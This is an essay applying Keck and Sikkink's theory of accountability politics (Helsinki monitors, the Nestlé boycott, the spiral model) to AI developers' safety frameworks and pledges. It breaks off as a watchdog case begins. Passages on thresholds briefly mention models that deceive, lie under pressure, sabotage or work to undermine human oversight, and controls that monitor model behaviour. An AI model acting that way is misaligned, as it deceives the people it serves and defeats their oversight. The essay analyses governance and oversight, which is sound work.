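# Keck and Sikkink's accountability politics and AI developers' safety frameworks: what outside advocacy can and cannot enforce

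## Keck and Sikkink's theory of accountability politics

In a safety framework, an AI developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Activists care whether developers follow these frameworks because the companies first wrote them voluntarily and do much of the testing themselves, so a broken promise could endanger people who had no way of knowing about it.

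Accountability politics is the effort to hold powerful actors to policies or principles they have previously stated. The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink named the tactic, which is much older than AI safety, in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), a study of campaigns on human rights, the environment and violence against women. Activists who use it don't have to argue over what the target ought to value, since the target has already settled that in public. They still have to show that the target's conduct doesn't match its statements, and to make it face consequences for the mismatch. Two decades later, in *Transnational Advocacy Networks*, Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito still treated Keck and Sikkink's book as the foundation of its field.

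### Advocacy networks and their tactics

The theory is about transnational advocacy networks, which consist of people and organisations in several countries who work on the same issue, share values and a vocabulary, and constantly exchange information. Campaigning groups are usually central, but Keck and Sikkink also included local movements, foundations, journalists, churches, trade unions and sympathetic officials in governments and international bodies. Members cooperate without anyone in command. Keck and Sikkink thought a shared idea of right and wrong distinguished these networks from those of banks, which cooperate for profit, and those of scientists who agree about how some part of the world works.

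These networks have no armies, little money and few votes. Keck and Sikkink identified four tactics the networks use instead, and most campaigns combine them.

Information politics means producing credible, usable facts quickly and getting them to where they will have the most effect. The network competes with its target as a source of facts, so one exaggeration can badly damage its credibility. Statistics alone seldom move anyone, so networks pair them with testimony from the people affected. The tools have changed a good deal since 1998. *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy* (Hall, Reiners and colleagues, 2025) describes student teams at Amnesty International that help verify video of abuses, and environmental groups that use satellites and drones to watch for deforestation and illegal fishing.

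Symbolic politics uses events, images or stories to help people understand a distant problem. The 1973 military coup in Chile was one such event. Because Chile had been one of Latin America's most stable democracies, activists could argue that if soldiers could seize power there, they could do it anywhere.

Leverage politics means getting a stronger party to press the target. Material leverage links the issue to money or goods, such as military aid, loans or trade. Moral leverage, which Keck and Sikkink also called the "mobilization of shame", exposes the target's behaviour to the judgement of others. It works only if the target cares what they think.

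Accountability politics begins when a target publicly commits itself to a principle. Governments often do this with little effort, to quieten critics. Keck and Sikkink thought activists could still quote such statements back at the government, a use overlooked by sceptics who dismiss them. The network then gathers evidence of what the target does in practice and compares it with the statement. Exposing the gap between the two embarrasses the target in front of people whose good opinion it wants, and the target may try to save face by closing the gap.

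An embarrassed target may save face by improving its conduct, but it can also dispute the evidence, silence whoever collected it, or withdraw the promise. Embarrassment alone gives it no reason to prefer improvement, so accountability politics depends on whatever makes the alternatives less attractive. In what Keck and Sikkink considered the best example, the target spent about a decade trying those alternatives.

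### The Helsinki Accords

In Helsinki on 1 August 1975, thirty-five states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and nearly every European country, signed the Final Act of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe. The Soviet leadership wanted the West to accept Eastern Europe's post-war borders. In return, it agreed to a principle on respect for human rights and a set of humanitarian provisions that diplomats called the third basket. The Final Act was a political declaration that no court could enforce.

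In May 1976, eleven Soviet citizens led by the physicist Yuri Orlov announced that they would monitor Soviet compliance with the Helsinki Final Act. In their founding declaration, which survives in A Chronicle of Current Events' *Moscow Helsinki Group* (1976), they said they would watch Principle VII, on human rights and freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and the section on humanitarian co-operation. Everything the group asked for was already in the agreement the Soviet Union had signed.

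Lyudmila Alexeyeva, a founding member, recalled in an article for the OSCE, the security organisation that grew out of the Helsinki process, that the group's equipment consisted of two old typewriters. But it had experienced activists who had already collected material for years, and foreign radio stations broadcast its reports into the Soviet Union. Listeners across the country learned that somebody was keeping a record, and they sent in more reports. Baptists, Adventists, Pentecostals and Catholics reported violations of religious freedom. Ukrainian, Lithuanian, Georgian and Armenian activists wrote about restrictions on their languages.

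The reports were meant for readers abroad. Orlov had been unable to reach his own government, and supposed that his appeal to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev got about as far as the regional KGB office. He concluded that a Soviet citizen had to approach Moscow through other governments. Keck and Sikkink called this the boomerang pattern. Activists whose own state refuses to hear them appeal to allies abroad, who press their own governments or an international body to put pressure on that state. According to Open Society Foundations' *Yuri Orlov and the Legacy of Helsinki Watch*, the Moscow group openly called on citizens of the other signatory states to form groups of their own. Groups soon appeared in Ukraine, Lithuania and Armenia, and in January 1977 Charter 77 announced itself in Czechoslovakia with the stated purpose of seeking compliance with the Final Act.

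Alexeyeva explained the group's reasoning. The signatories had agreed to meet and review one another's compliance. If the group's reports reached those meetings, the democratic states would demand that Moscow keep its word, and Moscow would have to listen because the Accords were too useful for it to let them collapse.

In December 1975, when even the French and Italian Communist parties were criticising Soviet abuses, the KGB chief, Yuri Andropov, told the Politburo that the authorities would have to go on jailing dissidents whatever foreigners thought. In his report, included in the National Security Archive's *Moscow Helsinki Group 40th Anniversary* (2016), he put the number of political prisoners at 860 and said that the KGB had given "prophylactic treatment" to another 63,108 people between 1971 and 1974. When the Moscow group later formed, the KGB watched it for some months and began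 arresting members in February 1977. A court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile for anti-Soviet agitation. By Alexeyeva's count, more than fifty members of the various Helsinki groups had lost their freedom by that autumn, and some prisoners died before their release. In 1985 the CIA judged that the Soviet authorities had "effectively repressed" open human rights activity.

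Keck and Sikkink wrote that the Accords helped to protect activists from repression. That claim is hard to reconcile with the record of the first ten years, but the arrests did bring in allies. Western newspapers covered the persecution, and readers responded by founding committees in the United States, Canada and Western Europe to press their own governments. Alexeyeva dates the effect of this pressure to the review conference that opened in Madrid in 1980, where the democratic states began to make the demands unanimously. At the next conference, in Vienna, the signatories recognised human rights in any member state as the common concern of all. In 1987 the Soviet Union released everyone it had convicted under the political articles of its criminal code.

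Alexeyeva credits the pressure, but she was a participant, and other things had changed by then. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985 wanting arms agreements with the West. Orlov went free in 1986, when the US and Soviet governments were settling a spy scandal and preparing for a summit at Reykjavik, according to the National Security Archive. A fair reading is that the monitors kept the prisoners on the agenda for a decade, and that the prisoners benefited when a Soviet leader wanted something from the governments that kept raising their names. On that reading, accountability politics needed leverage politics to succeed. A single case can't show how much each contributed, and later researchers used statistics on many governments to study that. In 1990 a Russian court body annulled Orlov's conviction, ruling that his criticism of officials for not complying with international agreements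 was not a crime.

The Soviet Union also could not amend the Final Act on its own. Thirty-four other states had signed it, and repudiating it would have put the border settlement at risk. An organisation that writes its own promise, and can change it without anyone else's agreement, can get out of it more easily than Brezhnev could.

### Nestlé and the length of the causal chain

Most of the targets in *Activists Beyond Borders* are governments, but Keck and Sikkink applied the same reasoning to a company. In the early 1970s, health workers and campaigners accused infant formula makers, the largest of which was Nestlé, of persuading mothers in poor countries to give up breastfeeding. Many of these mothers had no clean water to mix with the powder, or diluted it too much to make an expensive tin last, and their babies fell ill or starved. In 1974 the British charity War on Want published a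 pamphlet called *The Baby Killer*, which a small Swiss group translated as "Nestlé Kills Babies". Nestlé sued for libel and won, but the fine was only a token one, and the trial gave a handful of activists publicity they could never have afforded.

In 1977 American campaigners launched a consumer boycott of Nestlé, which exerted both material and moral leverage by threatening the company's sales and reputation. The campaign also pressed governments, and in 1981 the World Health Organization's member states adopted a code for marketing breast-milk substitutes. Only the United States voted against it. Switzerland and the Netherlands, both large exporters of formula, voted in favour, which Keck and Sikkink attribute to moral leverage. In 1984 Nestlé agreed to follow the code and the organisers called off the boycott.

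The Soviet Union had already signed its promise when the monitors began their work, but Nestlé's critics had no promise to use until they obtained one from the company after about a decade.

The campaigners won only part of what they wanted. Nestlé stopped advertising formula directly to mothers, but companies went on giving free supplies to hospitals. Keck and Sikkink regarded these supplies as the companies' most successful marketing method, since a mother who starts on formula in the maternity ward may have little milk by the time she goes home. They explain the difference by the length of the causal chain, the story that connects a wrongdoer to a harm. With advertising, the chain was short, because the company told a mother to use formula, she did, and the baby fell ill. With hospital supplies, a doctor or nurse stood in between, and the public assumed that medical staff would protect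 patients from commercial influence. The campaigners' account of who was to blame therefore persuaded fewer people, though it was equally true.

The wording of the promise is another, perhaps equally good, explanation. The 1981 code permitted donations of substitutes to institutions for infants who had to have them, so companies could argue that they were complying. The World Health Organization's members tightened the rule in 1986, and in 1988 activists resumed the boycott over free supplies. A gap between promise and practice is harder to expose when the target can cite a clause that seems to allow its conduct.

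Companies have since become common targets of human rights campaigns, and Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito count transnational corporations among the core ones. They also describe how taking on corporations can divide a network. When the United Nations held consultations on its guiding principles for business and human rights, some advocates defended voluntary principles while others refused to use them and demanded a binding treaty, and the two camps spent much of their energy attacking each other.

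### Stages of influence and the conditions for it

A campaign can succeed in some ways and fail in others, as the Nestlé boycott did, so Keck and Sikkink divided influence into five stages. The examples in the table apply these stages to the boycott.

| Stage | What changes | In the Nestlé campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | People begin to treat the issue as an issue | A pamphlet and a libel trial put infant formula in the news |
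| Stated position | The target, or the institutions around it, take a new public stance | Governments endorse a marketing code in 1981 |
| Procedure | Institutions set up new ways of handling the issue | Nestlé creates an audit commission in 1982 under the former US senator Edmund Muskie |
| Policy | The target changes its official rules | Nestlé agrees in 1984 to follow the code |
| Behaviour | The target acts differently | Advertising to mothers stops, while free supplies to hospitals continue |

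Keck and Sikkink spoke of stages because they believed the early ones make the later ones more likely. By claiming to protect an indigenous reserve, a government exposes itself to the charge that the reserve is in danger. The order is loose, though. At Helsinki, governments stated their position before there was a Moscow group to hold anyone to it.

Keck and Sikkink insisted most on separating policy from behaviour. They pointed out that Malaysia's official rules on logging in Sarawak may reveal little about what timber companies do if nobody enforces them. Behaviour is also the hardest stage to measure. In a chapter of Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito's edited volume, Sikkink argued that a network that becomes good at raising issues and circulating information can look ineffective, because people now see abuses that nobody used to record.

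Whether a campaign gets as far as behaviour depends, in the theory, on the issue, the network and the target.

The first factor is issue resonance. Keck and Sikkink found that networks organised most effectively around bodily harm to vulnerable people, provided that a short causal chain linked the harm to somebody identifiable. Networks also did well against the denial of legal equality, as with apartheid in South Africa. They did poorly on problems with diffuse or structural causes unless activists could isolate a part for which somebody was clearly responsible. This matters for AI because a developer that skips a promised safety test has usually not hurt anyone yet.

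The network itself must be dense, with many members, strong ties and a reliable flow of information between them. It has to include people close enough to the target to know what is happening and people with access to somebody powerful. If it has too few of either, the boomerang pattern is incomplete. A later chapter of the book compares two cases. When Mexican troops killed student protesters at Tlatelolco in 1968, the outside world barely responded, because no human rights network existed to gather the evidence and pass it on. Argentina's military government, which took power in 1976, faced such a network almost from the start. Connections are seldom spread evenly across a network, though. Network analysis by Amanda Murdie and colleagues, which Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito summarise, found that old, well-funded organisations in rich countries still hold a privileged position.

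A target is vulnerable when somebody has leverage over it and it is sensitive to that leverage. A campaign may fail if either condition is missing. A gap between what a target says and what it does can itself create the sensitivity, especially if the target is trying to raise its standing. In the late 1980s, Brazil's governments worried that the burning of the Amazon was damaging the country's image, and President José Sarney offered to host the 1992 United Nations environment conference partly to repair it.

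Local institutions also matter. Keck and Sikkink noticed that courts play a larger part in American politics than in most European democracies, which helps explain why the United States has so many advocacy groups that specialise in suing. A legal right is not enough on its own. In 1985 Brazil gave environmental and consumer groups standing to sue, but its courts moved so slowly that the right was of little use.

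### The spiral model

None of this explains why a government would keep making concessions after the first one failed to silence its critics. Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Sikkink addressed that question in *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), which followed eleven countries through what they called a five-phase spiral. In the first phase, repression, the government abuses people and outsiders know too little to respond. Once a network publicises the abuses, the government moves to denial. It rejects the criticism as foreign meddling, and in doing so joins an argument it could previously ignore. If the pressure lasts, it makes tactical concessions, such as freeing a few prisoners so that aid resumes. In the fourth phase, the norm gains prescriptive status, meaning that the government writes it into law and stops disputing that it applies. In the final phase, rule-consistent behaviour, officials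 follow the norm routinely.

The outcome depends mostly on the tactical concessions. Leaders make them insincerely and expect to give up little by them. But a concession gives opponents at home some room to organise and words to quote, and a government that keeps defending itself in the language of rights finds that language harder and harder to drop. Risse and his co-editors called this self-entrapment. It extends Keck and Sikkink's point about cheap talk by giving a reason why a promise that nobody meant might still come to bind the government that made it.

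The trap may also fail to close. Heavy repression can break the network inside the country first, which is roughly what the CIA thought had happened in the Soviet Union by 1985. In Tunisia, one of the eleven countries, President Ben Ali adopted the vocabulary of human rights soon after taking power in 1987, but his government jailed large numbers of its opponents in the early 1990s. *The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (2013), by the same editors, accepted that the first book had said too little about how a commitment turns into compliance. It added conditions, including how vulnerable the target is, materially and socially, and whether the people who make a promise control the people who have to carry it out. That last condition matters a great deal for a weak state with an unruly army. A company's management ordinarily has more control over its staff, so it has less excuse for failing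 to keep its promises.

### The motives of advocates

Keck and Sikkink defined advocacy networks by their shared principles and largely accepted activists' own accounts of their motives. Critics soon questioned how principled the networks' members were. In *The NGO Scramble* (2002), Alexander Cooley and James Ron studied aid organisations that worked on short, renewable contracts and found that competition for the next contract gave them reason to keep quiet about failing projects. In *The Marketing of Rebellion* (2005), Clifford Bob examined the local movements that start the boomerang pattern by seeking foreign support. He argued that they compete for this support and that the big international groups choose among them partly to suit their own needs. As a result, the ones that present themselves best often win support, while others with worse grievances go unheard.

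Mitchell and Schmitz (2013), in *Principled instrumentalism*, examine this question using interviews that they and their colleagues held with leaders of 152 transnational organisations registered as charities in the United States, working in fields from humanitarian relief to environmental protection. In later workshops, leaders acknowledged that competition was part of their daily lives but insisted that it was not their main concern. Mitchell and Schmitz use "principled instrumentalism" to mean that groups seek money and standing in order to serve their principles. That is plausible, but interviews are weak evidence for it, because few charity directors would tell a researcher that money came first. Cooley and Ron, by contrast, had looked at how organisations behaved.

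The need for money can also lead a group to ask for less. Hall and colleagues report that advocacy organisations have adopted business habits to secure funding and legitimacy, spend more staff time on administration, and tend to moderate their demands. Governments in 130 countries have also restricted non-governmental organisations' access to foreign funds. Groups with different values can use the same methods. CitizenGo, a conservative campaigning organisation with 18 million members, copied the digital techniques of its progressive rivals.

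Advocacy groups' self-interest does less damage to accountability politics than it might seem to when a group exposes a broken promise. If a target promised something and did not do it, that remains true whoever reports it and whoever paid for the report. Self-interest does its harm earlier, when groups decide which gaps between promise and conduct to look for, and afterwards, when they decide how hard to press a target they depend on for funds or access. Some organisations guard against this in how they raise money. Amnesty International relies mainly on members' dues, and Mitchell and Schmitz note that this helps to keep a group independent of large donors. A target will question its critics' motives in any case, so a network has a practical reason to have a good answer ready.

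### A checklist of conditions

Most of the conditions below come from Keck and Sikkink or from the spiral model. The conditions about rewriting the promise and witnesses' safety come from the Helsinki record.

- The target has made a public commitment, in words specific enough for an outsider to tell whether it has kept them. Loose wording gave the formula companies their defence over hospital supplies.
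- The target cannot quietly rewrite or withdraw the commitment, or would pay a price for doing so.
- Outsiders can get evidence of what the target does in practice, and the audience believes them.
- The people who supply that evidence can go on doing so. The KGB's most effective reply to the Moscow group was to arrest it.
- A short and clear story connects the broken promise to a harm, preferably to identifiable people.
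- The network is dense enough to join those who know what is happening to those who have influence.
- The target wants the good opinion of whoever is watching.
- Where shame is not enough, a stronger party controls something that the target wants and is willing to use it.
- The pressure lasts. Orlov's group waited eleven years for the release of the political prisoners.
- Somebody goes back afterwards to check behaviour as well as policy.

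## What AI developers have promised in writing

Each of the large AI developers publishes its own safety framework, and groups of companies have signed joint pledges at the urging of governments. Activists can quote both when they try to hold a developer to its word.

The three best-known frameworks are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (first published in September 2023), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (December 2023), and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024). They cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. According to The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), an overview by a site critical of the industry, all three have the same four parts. In each, the company names dangerous capabilities, describes how it will test for them, sets out the safeguards that a model with those capabilities needs, and promises to hold the model back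 if the safeguards fall short.

The last part no longer fits Anthropic well. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company committed in its first policy to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In the current version, 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises to delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors.

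### Thresholds and tests

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that calls for extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: one covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds, and the other covers models that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to design new ones. A third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. The fourth covers automated research, which Anthropic currently assesses only for AI research.

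Anthropic counts the automated research threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which Anthropic defines as a doubling of the rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of it and further acceleration likely. In the policy's example, the computing power developers use and the efficiency of their algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

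Anthropic has already had to apply this definition. In an amended prospectus on 10 November 2026, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated a day earlier. In that report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, Anthropic wrote that the model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026) argued in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy's wording supports this reading, since Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling. That wording also makes the company's claims harder for a critic to challenge, because the critic would have to show what the company expected and when.

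Anthropic doesn't specify which tests would settle such questions. It says it can't yet give that kind of detail in advance and that developers should instead make a strong argument for safety.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement as its main risk areas, or Tracked Categories. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new and irreversible. Each category has two thresholds, High for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier and Critical for models that could open up new ones. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had yet to release, having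 reached that conclusion the night before.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. They cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI research, and deceptive alignment, in which a model works to undermine human oversight. A September 2025 version added harmful manipulation. The company runs "early warning evaluations" designed to raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels.

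Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, first published frameworks in February 2025. Meta's original version covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and it reserved the highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. An outsider would have trouble proving that no other tool could have done the same. The version xAI adopted in August 2025 set numerical limits. For example, xAI would release a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Anyone who can use the model can repeat that test, but the limit is lenient, since a model could lie in 49 cases out of 100 and still pass.

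### Safeguards and the conduct of rivals

Anthropic's firmest promise about safeguards concerns known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It may change the details of its protections, but it commits to keeping them at least as robust as they are now. They currently include classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests and answers), limits on which users can be exempted from the classifiers, and rewards for people who find ways around them.

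For each threshold, the policy lists Anthropic's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another, and the two can differ a good deal. At the automated research threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even malicious insiders, including its chief executive, could not get significant help from the models in causing a catastrophe. Its own plan is to complete ambitious security research projects, log and analyse all critical development work, and test its models' behaviour systematically. Anthropic says it can't follow the recommendations unilaterally, because a careful developer that paused alone might leave the least careful ones to set the pace of development. Activists can still quote the recommendations as the company's considered view of what safety requires, but if Anthropic falls short of them, it can fairly reply that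 it never promised to meet them.

Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment, as needed, in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model past the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, and Anthropic has yet to match them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

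A developer can do more than it has promised. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy lets Anthropic pause whenever it thinks fit, and also lets it resume whenever it thinks fit unless one of the two situations above applies.

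OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards before release once a model reaches High, and during development as well once it reaches Critical. But the company may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that the sections on safeguards say almost nothing about how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment". That seems right about the safeguards but less so about the thresholds, which OpenAI publicly applied to Astra.

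Google DeepMind recommends security levels for the whole field and has written that one company's precautions are worth much less if others don't take them. All three developers' frameworks therefore take rivals' conduct into account in some form. A campaigner who accuses one developer of taking too few precautions can expect it to point to the other two.

### Publication, decisions and amendments

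Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover the models the company has released and some it uses only internally, describe the evidence about what they can do, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic may remove material for legal, commercial, security or privacy reasons, but it must disclose that each redaction exists. The latest report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and also lists the changes to the company's policy since the previous report. OpenAI promised in April 2025 to publish reports on its safeguards as well as on its models' capabilities. The clearest disclosure promise in Google DeepMind's framework is that the company aims to inform government authorities if a model reaches a Critical Capability Level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

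Company executives make the decisions, and none of the frameworks gives an outsider a veto. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. The board and the trust have to approve a Risk Report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar dangers. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of staff makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Google leaves the decisions to internal governance councils.

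The companies also amend their own frameworks. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company has issued nine versions in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026. Some amendments loosened earlier promises, but others made the text clearer or stricter. According to Anthropic's (2026) public record of changes, readers found the February definition of the automated research threshold ambiguous because it could have referred to either AI progress or researchers' productivity. The company clarified the definition in April. Later that month, it gave the trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

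### The joint pledges

A company can rewrite its own framework, but it cannot rewrite a text that others have signed. AI developers have signed several.

On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have both staff and outsiders try to make their systems do harm, a practice known as red-teaming, and to report publicly on the systems' abilities and limitations. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text of the pledge, limits any promise about particular models to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier". A company whose new model trails a rival's might therefore say that the pledge doesn't cover it. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force,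 so a company might now say that SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, has replaced part of the pledge.

In *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, Nonnecke (2023) saw more force in the commitments than most critics did. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and she expected the promised testing to produce documents that the agency could use as evidence. She acknowledged that the companies had a financial incentive to make those documents flattering.

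In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, which helps explain why the first frameworks from Meta and xAI date from that month. They also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. This last promise is the most demanding in any of the joint pledges, and the companies made no exception for what their rivals might do. Because Anthropic signed, a campaigner could reasonably quote the promise against its present policy, but Anthropic could reply that each company chooses its own thresholds.

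President Donald Trump signed the most recent American pledge, a two-page text, on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection, which had all signed in 2023, did not sign this one.

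Under the accord, each company should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

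Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball noted that nobody had announced a way to enforce it, and that Trump still opposed federal legislation. In Keck and Sikkink's terms, Trump was offering moral leverage but not material leverage.

A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October and told the companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 3 December the White House published dates that the six companies had agreed with the task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has until 31 December 2026 to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and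 should "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

The September text had no dates, so the new deadline helps outsiders monitor the companies. On 1 January a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor. But the pledges remain voluntary, and the companies have set no date by which the auditors must finish their work.

Other pledges are less useful to campaigners. In early December several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed the Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British body, had drafted the ten principles after developers met King Charles III. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* quotes the aim of "a human-centred approach" to AI, but it is hard to think of conduct that would clearly violate that.

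### Who can check each clause

Outsiders can check some promises using public information, such as whether a company published a system card on the day it released a model. To check whether the company ran a test properly, they need access to its records or systems. Evidence alone cannot settle whether a risk is "acceptable", because the answer depends on how much danger a person is willing to tolerate. The table sorts eight clauses from Anthropic's current policy by whether and how outsiders can check them.

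| What Anthropic promises | Who can check | How |
|---|---|---|
| To publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Anyone | Compare the publication dates |
| To publish each new version of the policy by the day it takes effect, and to log the changes | Anyone | Compare the versions |
| To share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees | Someone with access | Ask staff or inspect records |
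| To investigate staff reports of noncompliance promptly and protect those who make them | Someone with access | Inspect case files and interview staff |
| To keep its protections against weapons misuse at least as robust as they are now | Mostly someone with access | Outsiders can try to get past the classifiers, but can't inspect internal security |
| To get an external review if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions | Anyone, in part | The public can see whether a review appears, but Anthropic judges whether a model is highly capable |
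| To explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks | No one, beyond seeing that an explanation exists | People can disagree about the answer even if they have all the facts |
| When clearly ahead of competitors, to delay until there is a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | No one | Anthropic judges its own lead and the strength of the argument |

The clauses that anyone can check are mostly about paperwork, while those that would matter most in an emergency depend on Anthropic's judgement. A campaign built on what the public can verify will therefore tend to be about late or missing documents. These complaints matter because the documents contain much of the evidence that outsiders need for any more serious complaint.

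The external review clause shows that one definition can determine whether a promise applies. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it concludes that the model has crossed the automated research threshold. In November it concluded, based on models it expected to build, that it had met the threshold, although its newest released model had not, according to the system card. On a literal reading, the company could have met its threshold without having a highly capable model, so the duty to seek a review might not yet apply.

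Anthropic had already given METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, a private version of the August Risk Report and extensive other non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed the company's "early warning threshold". Someone who had read only the public report could not have reached that judgement with the same confidence.

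Access has limits too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out the same day, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the redactions that mattered, but the public cannot check much of the reasoning. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain how to interpret it.

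For some promises, outsiders can check the deadline but must rely on the developer for the result. Alongside the policy, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that it says are "not hard commitments". One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks (ways to get past a model's safeguards) by 1 January 2027. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached the goal on 6 October. That was before the deadline, but Anthropic built the method, ran the comparison and graded the result itself.

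### Comparison with the Helsinki Accords

In the Helsinki Final Act, the Soviet Union had to accept human rights language that it was unlikely to have written on its own. An AI developer writing its own framework chooses what to promise and how to word it without having to compromise with anyone, so it can avoid wording that would later cause trouble. The joint pledges are more like the Final Act in this respect, because governments helped bring them about.

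The other Helsinki signatories could also challenge Moscow at the review meetings. Anthropic makes its promises to the public, and its policy gives no outside party a right to demand an answer. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can insist on an external review, but it is part of Anthropic's own governance. Under the 2026 accord, the companies at least face a government that has set deadlines and holds meetings, as the Helsinki states did. But if that one government loses interest, there are no others to keep raising the subject, as there were among the thirty-odd other Helsinki states.

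The frameworks are often more precise than the Helsinki Final Act. Principle VII of the Act used very general words to commit governments to respecting human rights, while Anthropic's framework specifies intervals, numbers of employees and a cost ratio. Such detail makes a breach easy to define. In 2024, for example, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month limit in its first policy. It then extended the limit to six months.

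Yet the vaguer Soviet promise was in some ways easier to monitor. Exact wording helps outsiders only if they can see the conduct it describes. When the Soviet authorities jailed someone for his opinions, the prisoner had a name, a family and a date of arrest, details that could be recorded with two typewriters. A poorly run safety test leaves evidence mainly on the company's own computers.

The biggest difference is in who must approve changes. The Soviet Union needed the other signatories' agreement to amend the Helsinki Accords, while Anthropic needs only its own board's approval to amend its framework. The only public notice Anthropic must give is to publish the new text by the day it takes effect, though it keeps the old versions on its website, where anyone can compare them.

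## How outsiders compare practice with the promise

To show that an AI developer has broken a promise, an outsider needs the wording that was in force at the time and evidence of what the company did. Most of that evidence comes from the company.

### One check from start to finish

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes to AI developers' safety policies and violations of those policies on a public dashboard called Watchtower. In February 2026 it looked into an upgrade to Deep Think, a setting that improves how Google's Gemini 3 models handle hard problems. Gallagher recounts the group's exchange with Google in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

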